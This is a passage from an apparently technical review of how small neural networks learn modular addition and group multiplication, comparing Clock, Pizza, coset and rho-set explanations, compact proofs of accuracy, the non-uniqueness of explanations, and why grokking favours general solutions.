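McCracken and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes from examining the networks in too much detail. In their view, all these networks approximate one divide-and-conquer scheme related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The theorem makes it possible to add modulo 91 by working separately with remainders after division by 7 and by 13, since 91 = 7 × 13. Take 45 + 56:

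- Divided by 7, the two numbers leave 3 and 0, so the answer must leave 3. That allows 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87.
- Divided by 13, they leave 6 and 4, so the answer must leave 10. That allows 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.

Only 10 is on both lists, and 45 + 56 is indeed 101 − 91 = 10.

A wave can encode a number's remainder. At frequency 35 modulo 91, adding 1 to a number moves it 35/91, or 5/13, of a turn around a circle, so numbers that are 13 apart land on the same point. The numbers at each point all leave the same remainder when divided by 13, and together they form a coset.

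A prime modulus has no exact cosets of this kind, but it has approximate ones. At frequency 14 modulo 113, the numbers 8 away from the right answer have the scores closest to its own, followed by those 16 away. Together with the right answer, these numbers form what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency gives a different set, and adding the scores across frequencies singles out the one number that is in all of them.

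Individual neurons fit the scheme as well. The input to a typical first-layer neuron is close to

cos(ω(a−s)) + cos(ω(b−t))

where s and t are the neuron's preferred values for a and b. Its output weights favour answers near s+t. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes the same alignment between input and output waves.

McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers and on networks without attention, with one to four layers, over a wide grid of training settings with ten seeds each. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% in most settings. First layers needed only the simple form above, but later layers of transformers also needed product terms. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to several thousand. One-layer networks without a learned embedding instead used every available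 frequency. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding an embedding or a second layer changes this.

The link to the exact theorem is weaker. Modulo 66, networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. But over 100,000 seeds modulo 91, all frequencies appeared about equally often, as they did modulo the prime 89. One modulo-91 network examined closely in the paper uses frequencies 35, 25 and 8, plus a small group of neurons centred on 42. Frequencies 35 and 42 both give remainders after division by 13, but none of the four gives remainders after division by 7, so this network is not running the textbook method. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to learn the exact theorem, and results like these led them to the approximate version.

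Their scheme also rules out less than it may seem to. An approximate coset can extend any number of steps in either direction, and the paper acknowledges that every wave-shaped neuron satisfies its main theorem about approximate cosets. The substantive findings are that neurons are close to single waves across many settings and that a few frequencies are enough. Neither finding shows whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza, because the scheme doesn't specify how the network turns two separate inputs into a wave in their sum.

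### A Pizza inside the Clock

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, deals with that step directly. The researchers downloaded the models Zhong and colleagues published, including the Clock. They took all the neurons at one frequency, collected the inputs to the ReLU on every pair of numbers, and looked at the shape these values form.

If attention had already added the angles, the values would depend only on the sum and would lie on a circle. They would instead fill a disc if attention had only averaged the embeddings, because two nearly opposite embeddings average to a point near the centre. In both models, the values filled a disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of their variation. So the neurons in the published Clock model receive the input expected under the Pizza algorithm.

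The paper attributes the disc to the neurons' preferred values. When each neuron prefers the same value for both inputs (s = t in the formula above), the group depends only on the sum of the two embedded points. When the preferences are independent, the values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. This happened in networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs. With fixed or ordinary attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close to equal. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

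This is strong evidence against the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, where attention does the multiplying. It challenges the original account of the modulo-113 network less, because in that account attention supplies products at only two of the five frequencies, and the formula for the logits does not depend on where the products come from.

"Does not occur" is also too strong for the paper's data. An appendix reports that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive product terms before the ReLU, and describes attention as a weak non-linearity. The two older measures still partly separate the designs. On gradient symmetricity, the paper rates the difference between fixed and ordinary attention as very strong, although the scores overlap. Ordinary attention seems to do some of the multiplying in some networks, but seldom all of it.

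A different kind of network comes closer to a true Clock. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Given images of two letters, with A to W standing for 0 to 22, the model had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23.

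With one fixed image per letter, the model used four frequencies: 1, 3, 7 and 9. Its attention shares and the contents they multiply contained waves that each depended on only one of the two numbers being added. In the neurons' inputs, before the cut-off function, these waves had mostly disappeared and products of waves dominated. Kim and colleagues then looked for the cosine and sine of the sum in these products. At frequency 1, the coefficients for the cosine were 138,910 and −139,849, nearly equal and opposite, as the angle-addition identity requires. Across the four frequencies, the identities accounted for 87% to 96% of the variation. This check covers only one small model, but it shows that training can produce a network where attention does most of the multiplying.

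When each letter had 256 different handwritten images, the original design failed to generalize, and making it wider did not help. Adding a layer of neurons before the attention raised accuracy on unseen pairs to 94%. Images of the same letter formed clearer clusters after this extra layer, so the input to the attention was closer to a fixed symbol for each letter.

Kim and colleagues also found that the model did the arithmetic early in the drawing process. They replaced the partly drawn answer with a noisy image of a wrong letter and let the model continue. The model could correct the letter in the early steps, but from step 20 of 50 onwards it never did. The periodic structure in its neurons faded as the drawing progressed. Kim and colleagues leave open whether these findings apply to tasks other than modular addition.

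### The non-circular networks remain unexplained

McCracken and colleagues say they have answered all the open questions about non-circular embeddings. They attribute the odd shapes to plotting two components with different frequencies against each other. In their modulo-91 network, the first two components both have frequency 35 and form a circle. Plotting the first against the third, which has frequency 8, gives a looping curve.

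This explains some strange-looking plots but cannot explain the low pass rates, because the circularity test scores each component separately, against the frequency that fits it best. A network whose components are all pure waves therefore gets a perfect score regardless of how they are paired. The networks that failed must have components that mix frequencies or are not waves at all.

Other results from McCracken and colleagues make mixing plausible. In narrower networks, many neurons carry a weaker second frequency, which fades as the number of neurons grows from 512 to more than 16,000. The standard one-layer networks of Zhong and colleagues had 512 neurons. The fitted waves also succeeded across so many settings that networks with no waves are probably uncommon. But the training conditions were different, and nobody has reported running these tests on the networks that failed the threshold.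 *On the geometry and topology of representations* does not settle the question, because its theory assumes circular embeddings and single-wave neurons.

More recent training runs at one standard setting support the finding that networks regularly use waves. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, with two separate sets of symbols for the same numbers. They analysed 20 networks in each of five conditions, choosing only networks that were at least 98% accurate on unseen pairs. In all 100, removing the main wave components lowered accuracy by at least 96 percentage points. The networks therefore depend on waves, but this test can't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, because both would lose accuracy.

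### The answer depends on the level of description

Two runs with different frequencies have different-looking weights, but for a prime modulus the difference is largely one of naming, and few people would call them different algorithms. Riemenschneider and Frank count 12,656 ways to relabel the 113 numbers that keep every addition correct, and relabelling can turn one frequency into any other. It is harder to say whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, and usage varies. Riemenschneider and Frank still call the standard mechanism the Clock, but note that other algorithms may emerge. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, presents the Clock and the Pizza as separate algorithms and also cites the 2025 work as unifying them.

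Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that "the same algorithm" has no useful meaning until someone chooses a level of detail. They tested a similarity score on transformers hand-coded to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sorted the list and two counted its entries. The score distinguished individual procedures, but it averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. Like the sorting procedures, the Clock and the Pizza may follow a common plan with different steps.

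McCracken and colleagues compare their scheme to a standard method for searching a network of links, which is the same method whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a list or a queue. In an appendix, they place the scheme at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves and not how. All accurate networks agree at that level because they solve the same problem, though the scheme describes more than the problem being solved.

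Descriptions at different levels also predict different things. The Pizza formula correctly predicts which pairs Model A gets wrong when only one circle is left, but the approximate remainder scheme does not. The remainder scheme predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, but the Clock and Pizza formulas do not.

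## How do we know that a published explanation is right and complete?

Two descriptions of a network at different levels can both be true, but when researchers disagree about the same kind of network at the same level of detail, at least one account must be wrong or incomplete. For example, three teams gave three different explanations of networks trained to combine shuffles of five objects, each with evidence that looked convincing.

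There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects in five slots. Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle, one of the 120 leaves everything in place, and every shuffle can be undone by a shuffle. A set whose elements combine like this is called a group, and this one is called S₅. The numbers 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113. The order of shuffles matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition. Swapping slots 1 and 2 and then slots 2 and 3 moves the object in slot 1 to slot 3, but doing the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to slot 2.

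Below, ab means shuffle b followed by shuffle a. The network receives symbols for a and b and outputs a logit for each of the 120 possible results. Each input can also be any of the 120 shuffles, so the full table has 14,400 pairs. The network has no attention, and each input has its own embedding. Both embeddings feed a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

### Multiplying matrices

A 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones can stand for a shuffle of five objects, with a 1 in row i and column j if the object in slot j moves to slot i. Multiplying the matrices for shuffles a and b then gives the matrix for ab. A representation is any way of writing a group's elements as matrices that has this property. The 5 × 5 matrices are partly redundant, because a shuffle never changes the total of five numbers. Removing the redundancy leaves 4 × 4 matrices, called the standard representation. The sign representation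 assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. S₅ has seven representations that cannot be broken down further, including the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every shuffle.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network uses these matrices in three steps. Writing ρ(a) for the matrix of a:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply by the matrix of the shuffle that undoes c, and add up the diagonal of the result. This total, the trace, is the score for c.

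If c is the right answer, multiplying ab by the inverse of c gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the standard representation, the score is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same position, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and the closest wrong answers, which have two objects swapped, score 2. In the sign representation, the right answer scores 1 and those wrong answers score −1, so adding the two representations' scores with equal weight doubles the gap from 2 to 4.

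For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(ω(a+b−c)). Nanda and colleagues had found the same formula, up to a factor of two, so the proposal covered both tasks.

The evidence followed the pattern of the modulo-113 work. In the main network, the traces of the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation lowered the test loss by 70%. The neurons formed separate groups, with 7 for the sign representation, 119 for the standard one and 2 that were always off. In the 119 standard neurons, 11.3% of the variation matched ρ(ab), while about 77% depended on a or b alone. Yet the network relied on the ρ(ab) part, because removing it raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than giving all 120 answers equal probability (4.79).

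Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on S₅ from different seeds. Most learned two representations, usually sign and standard, but some learned more or different ones. None learned the six-dimensional representation. They also trained networks on seven groups, in two architectures with four seeds each: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the shuffles of five and six objects, and the even shuffles of five. Matrices from the same family appeared throughout, but which ones a network learned varied from run to run. They therefore concluded that universality holds in its weak form but not its strong form.

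Their summary table shows mixed results from keeping only the terms the algorithm needs. This lowered the average loss from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ for S₅ transformers, but raised it from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.26 for transformers that add modulo 118. So the part of the modular addition networks that the explanation treats as noise was helping to reduce the loss.

### Sorting shuffles into cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the same architecture and task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. The paper proposed that the network uses subgroups and cosets instead.

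The 24 shuffles that leave slot 5 alone form a subgroup, a smaller group inside S₅, because doing two of them in a row also leaves slot 5 alone. Following each of the 24 with the same extra shuffle gives a coset. For example, if the extra shuffle swaps slots 1 and 5, the coset is the 24 shuffles that move the object in slot 5 to slot 1. There are five such cosets, one for each slot the object can end up in, and together they contain all 120 shuffles. Doing the extra shuffle first gives another kind of coset, which groups shuffles by where the object that ends up in slot 5 started.

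A typical neuron helps to detect whether the combined shuffle takes the object in slot 5 to slot 1. Suppose b moves that object to slot k, and a moves the object in slot m to slot 1. The object gets to slot 1 only if k and m are equal. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from b as k goes from 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from a as m goes from 1 to 5. The total is 2(k − m), which is zero exactly when k and m are equal.

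ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so this neuron is active only when k is greater than m. A second neuron, with all the signs reversed, is active only when k is less than m. If either neuron is active, the object does not end up in slot 1, and the output weights favour the answers that put it elsewhere. The 25 combinations of starting slot and final slot are together enough to identify every shuffle.

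Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the 720 shuffles of six objects. For over 99% of the neurons, grouping the inputs by the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in the neuron's response, and for most of these, almost no variation remained within a coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

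They also offered another explanation for the strongest evidence for matrices, the match between the logits and the traces. If the network counts how many cosets ab and c share, its logits will correlate with the traces even if it never multiplies matrices. For the standard representation, the number of shared cosets is exactly the trace plus 1, because sharing a coset of the kind described above means putting a particular object in the same slot. We therefore can't tell from the logits which account is right.

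### What both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. Both explanations lacked a geometric structure that Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a set of points that each matrix of a representation only rearranges.

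The easiest example to picture comes from S₄, the group of shuffles of four objects. One of its representations consists of 3 × 3 matrices that rotate and reflect a tetrahedron, rearranging its four corners just as the shuffles rearrange the objects. Wu and colleagues extracted such a tetrahedron directly from the weights of a trained network. For S₅ and its standard representation, the equivalent is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

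The network also learns a direction u, which gives every corner a height. There is at least one neuron for each pair of corners v and w, and it compares two heights:

- the height of the corner that a moves to v
- the height of the corner that b moves w to

If the combined shuffle moves w to v, these are the same corner and the difference is zero. The coset neuron above works this way, with heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The new finding is that all 25 pairs are present and use the same direction u, and that the output weights come from the same corners. Adding up the 25 neurons gives the score for a candidate c:

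score(c) = −Σ (v·ρ(c)w) · ReLU(v·ρ(a)u − u·ρ(b)w)

The sum runs over all pairs of corners, and the dot denotes the dot product. The ReLU part is the difference in heights, and the part in front of it is the output weight. If the corners are at distance 1 from the centre, v·ρ(c)w is 1 when c moves w to v and −¼ otherwise. An active neuron therefore lowers the scores of the candidates that move w to v and slightly raises all the others.

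Collecting the terms shows why the right answer scores highest. The score for a candidate c is a constant minus 5/4 of a penalty. For each corner w, the penalty compares the heights of two corners. The first is where b moves w, and the second is the corner that a would move to where c sends w. If the second is higher, the difference is added to the penalty. For the right answer, the two corners are always the same, so the penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, the second set of heights is a rearrangement of the first, so at least one must be higher, as long as all the heights differ. With the heights above, the closest wrong answers score 2.5 points lower than the right one. This gap is the same for all 14,400 pairs because the score depends only on how c differs from ab.

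The account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations, the standard one and a version of it multiplied by the sign. The researchers expected networks to learn the two about equally often, but the standard one was much more common. The smallest set of corners for the standard representation has 5 members, so a full circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The smallest set for the other representation has 10, so a full circuit needs 10² = 100 of the network's 128 neurons.

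Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest sets also ranks them by how often networks learned them. They already knew the frequencies when they compared the two, and Chughtai and colleagues described three of the representations in the middle of the ranking as about equally common, so the exact order there is not strong evidence. The extremes fit well. The six-dimensional representation, which no network learned, would need 400 neurons. One of the two five-dimensional representations fits less well, because some networks learned it even though a full circuit needs 144 neurons. A network with 128 neurons can only have learned an incomplete version.

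### Turning an explanation into a proof

The third account sounds better than the first two but could still be wrong, so Wu and colleagues tested it and the coset account using compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A compact proof guarantees that a network is right on at least a certain percentage of inputs, and takes less computation than running the network on all of them. Running every input gives the exact percentage but requires no understanding of the network. The idea is that someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of the checking.

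Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. In the ρ-set account the lead is the same for every pair, so a single run is enough.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones, for each pair.
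4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this distance. On those pairs the real network must be right.

For example, suppose the margin is 2.5, and the real network's logit for the right answer is at most 1 lower than the ideal, while its logits for wrong answers are at most 1 higher. These errors can reduce the lead by at most 2, so the right answer stays at least 0.5 ahead. If the errors could add up to 3, the program would not count the pair, even if the network gets it right.

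A false explanation can produce only a weak guarantee, not a false one, because the program measures the distance to the real network in step 3. This makes the method usable on explanations from any source, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to assess both their accuracy and their simplicity.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and tried the program on each:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
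|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

The ρ-set account gave an average guaranteed accuracy of 50.4%, but the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half. The coset account gave a guarantee of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues report no proof based on the matrix account, in which the neurons multiply matrices by an unspecified method.

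Saving a second and a half is of no practical use, and the time does not include finding the explanation. But the advantage grows with the size of the group. With the same number of neurons, checking a group ten times as large would take about 1,000 times as long by running every pair, but only about 100 times as long with the program.

Wu and colleagues looked into the failures and found that 45 of the networks did not fit their account. In some of these, different neurons used different directions instead of a common u. These networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had got stuck at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of corners had no neuron. The average guarantee for the 55 networks without either problem was 91.7%. The same kinds of problems affected 48% of the networks trained on shuffles of four objects and 78% of those trained on the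 even shuffles of five.

All 100 of the S₅ networks had the features that the two earlier teams had reported. Each neuron's weights belonged to a single representation, and its response was roughly constant on cosets. But when researchers tried to prove something about the networks, they found that they understood about half of them, rather than all 100, as those features had suggested.

A weak guarantee is harder to interpret than a strong one. The explanation may be wrong, or the program may rely on overly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues say the second may have happened with the coset account, which they had to translate into a program themselves. They also failed to get useful guarantees about the loss, even from their own account. So their result is good evidence for the ρ-set account in 45 networks, but much weaker evidence against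 the coset account as a partial description.

### Experiments that could not tell the accounts apart

Stander and colleagues argued that researchers should treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tried to disprove it. Besides observing their 128 networks, they ran a series of interventions on them, and every result matched the coset account's predictions. They gave special weight to the finding that replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss even further, which they thought the matrix account could not explain.

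Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and 0 by itself, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks. The results went in the same direction every time. Each cell below gives the average accuracy and loss.

| Change to the network | Shuffles of five | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
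| None | 99.99%, 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55%, 0.071 |
| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 1%, 4.76 | 3.85%, 4.15 |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100%, 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69%, 0.066 |
| Reverse the signs of one | 0%, 22.4 | 0%, 17.2 |
| Use the absolute value instead of ReLU | 100%, 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88%, 0.0045 |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88%, 0.029 | 49.8%, 1.79 |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98%, 0.0021 | 83.2%, 0.78 |

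The absolute-value result has a simple explanation that does not involve cosets. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. In these networks, the x/2 terms cancel when the output weights add up the neurons, leaving only the |x|/2 terms. Replacing ReLU with |x| therefore roughly doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that is nearly always right.

McCracken and colleagues might reply that networks with a prime modulus do use cosets, though only approximate ones. But Stander and colleagues tested an account based on exact subgroups, and their experiments would have supported that account for these networks too.

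Ablations and other interventions are still useful, since a result that contradicted the coset account would have been strong evidence against it. But an intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that other explanations predict a different result, and in this case nobody had worked out what the others predicted. The experiment in which Zhong and colleagues reduced a network to one circle was more informative because the Clock and the Pizza predict failures on different pairs.

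### Opening the ReLU layer

The earlier accounts of modular addition also left open how the ReLU layer works. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every input to confirm that the neurons of a Pizza network double the angle of the midpoint. Yip and colleagues do not consider this an explanation of the layer, because the description is as long as the table of the layer's outputs.

They trained Pizza networks to add modulo 59 and compared where each neuron's input wave starts (its phase, φ) with where its output wave starts. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. They recognised the sum over neurons as an approximation to an integral:

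∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(ω(a+b−c))

where φ runs once round the circle. A standard way to estimate the area under a curve is to fill it with narrow rectangles and add up their areas. Here each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the total comes close to the score that the algorithm needs. The exact phases do not matter much as long as there are enough of them around the circle.

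In Yip and colleagues' main network, the actual error of this approximation was between 3% and 5%, depending on the frequency. Without running every input, they could only prove upper bounds of between 48% and 70%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation accounts for some of the network's behavior, but these bounds are far above the actual error. The rectangles are unevenly spaced, and where an overlap sits next to a gap, the errors partly cancel. They had no quick way to calculate how much cancels, so their bounds leave the cancellation out.

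They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different seeds. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the account requires. For 82% of the 358 frequencies in those 100 networks, the real errors were all under 10%. This success rate is better than the ρ-set account's, but the main analysis still leaves out a third of the networks.

Their work also shows that a formula can fit a network's logits well without describing how the network computes them. In the main network, the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula for 86%, but the attention was fixed and the neurons carried out the Pizza calculation. The logits looked like a Clock's because most neurons also had a weaker second wave at twice the main frequency. Like the companion circles in Model A, this wave adds a correction that helps the right answer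 when the two inputs are nearly opposite. When Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the logits that comes from the absolute-value half of ReLU, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of its variation and the Clock formula for 85%.

### Why short proofs give weak guarantees

Gross and colleagues had run into the same difficulty in an easier setting. They trained 151 small transformers, with attention but no layer of neurons, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, using a simple method. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network then copies the number that gets the most attention.

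There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation to avoid checking them all. Three of them show the pattern:

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations (rounded to a power of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Separate the attention from the copying | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
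| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is far below the real accuracy. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better in networks that matched the explanation more closely, as we would expect if the method measures understanding.

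The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, but it is computed by multiplying several matrices, each of which differs slightly from its simplified version. In the real network, these differences largely cancel. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination, and the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for such cancellation, and that the problem gets worse with more layers. One response, used in mechanistic estimates, is to give up worst-case guarantees and estimate the typical case.

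Even good explanations of tiny networks only partly meet the standard of compact proofs. These proofs also work only for properties that someone can state exactly, such as accuracy on a known set of inputs.

### Can several explanations fit the same network?

The three accounts of the shuffle networks turned out to be compatible. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron that belongs to a single representation and is constant on cosets must have the form given by the ρ-set account. But several conflicting explanations might also fit the same network.

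Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for conflicting explanations in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They defined two explanations as conflicting if both try to explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

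They began with a common strategy of finding a part of the network that does the job alone and then interpreting it. They tried every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed all the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 readings per sub-network, or about 45,500 in total.

The numbers are so high because a neuron's output can take many values, and whoever interprets it must choose which ones count as "on". Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both its inputs are off, about 1 when one is on, and 3 when both are on. It looks like an OR gate if the cutoff for "on" is 0.5 and an AND gate if the cutoff is 2. Both readings can be consistent with the rest of the network.

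Next they did the opposite, starting from a candidate algorithm and searching for it in the network. To test each candidate, they changed a value inside the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that reproduced those layers' results.

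It is debatable how much this matters for the addition and shuffle networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation can easily fit all of them, whereas an explanation of the modulo-113 network must fit 12,769 pairs, with 113 logits for each. The first strategy also tests only whether a sub-network can do the task alone, while Chughtai, Nanda and their colleagues also checked whether the full network still works without the sub-network. A compact proof would require the weights to be numerically close to an idealised version, which is much stricter than allowing any threshold that works.

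Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and they don't need to choose between them. This reply is reasonable for many purposes, but anyone who accepts it gives up the claim that the network contains one particular algorithm, which is what people usually mean when they say that gradient descent found an algorithm.

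Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They are more hopeful about stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out.

The problem may be peculiar to toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think that anyone who believes it should show why the problem would disappear at a larger scale. One of their experiments gives a partial reason. When they trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four gates. Adding more did not reduce the number significantly further, and the networks still had more than one explanation.

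## Why does training settle on these solutions?

Networks that grok first memorise the training pairs, then move towards a solution built from waves, even though memorising already gets every training pair right. Researchers differ on how much of this change they attribute to weight decay, the training data, the random starting weights and the symmetry of the task.

### From memorised answers to waves

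Nanda and colleagues followed the modulo-113 network through training with two measures, each based on removing part of its logits.

Restricted loss is calculated using only the parts that the algorithm needs, which are a constant and the terms for the sine and cosine of the sum at the five key frequencies. It falls as these terms become able to solve the task on their own.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all 56 frequencies, so removing the five key ones should hardly affect them. A low excluded loss therefore means the network still gets its training answers from memory. The loss rises as the network comes to rely on the waves.

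| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

According to the two measures, the network built its addition algorithm gradually over the 8,000 epochs before its test scores suddenly improved, at around epoch 10,000. They also indicate that the scores improved when the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering. The test scores alone do not show the earlier, gradual progress.

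The sum of the squared weights fell slowly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which points to weight decay as the cause. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and it did not happen without weight decay or a similar constraint on the weights.

Both measures depend on knowing the key frequencies, which researchers learn from the finished network. Researchers can use the measures to describe a training run afterwards, but Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come.

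### Why weight decay favours the general solution

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain the switch by how large the weights must be for each solution. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Once a network gets its training pairs right, it can still lower the loss by making its logits larger, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces larger logits from weights of the same size.

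A memorising circuit stores something for every training pair, so it needs more weight as the training set grows. A circuit that adds needs no more weight for 5,000 pairs than for 2,000. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training set size. Weight decay favours the adding circuit when the training set is larger than this, and the memorising circuit when it is smaller. Explaining the delay in grokking requires a further assumption, that networks learn the adding circuit more slowly.

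They tested this on small transformers that add modulo 113. To measure how large the weights must be for memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. As predicted, these networks needed larger weights to produce a given logit as the number of training pairs grew, while networks that had learned to add did not.

The theory also predicted that a network that adds perfectly would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small subset of the same pairs. Nobody had reported this effect before Varma and colleagues tested the prediction, confirmed it and named it ungrokking. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell sharply once the subset was below a certain size. As the theory also predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The algorithm still fit the smaller training set, but the network lost it because memorising so few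 pairs required smaller weights.

Near the critical dataset size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six settled at a middling accuracy, such as 83%. This is weaker support because the theory allowed for such mixtures but didn't require them.

These are good tests because the predictions were specific and came before the results. But grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, as in the million-step run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. They leave open why general circuits take longer to learn.

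The larger gap in the efficiency argument is that it doesn't explain why the circuit training settles on would be one a person can follow. It explains only why training favors a general solution over a lookup table, and a collection of overlapping partial rules may also need no extra weight for each new example.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Progress Measures* that weight decay plays a smaller role and only spaces the embeddings evenly. They also argue that the choice of training pairs limits test accuracy, because the network can get an unseen pair right only if a training pair with the same answer is close to it in the table. They measure progress by the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers.

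This is hard to accept as the mechanism for modular addition. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no information about which are consecutive. Doubling every number modulo a prime keeps all the sums correct but changes which numbers are neighbours. Weight decay also shrinks the embeddings, which lowers the average distance between them however they are arranged.

### Why each neuron carries a single wave

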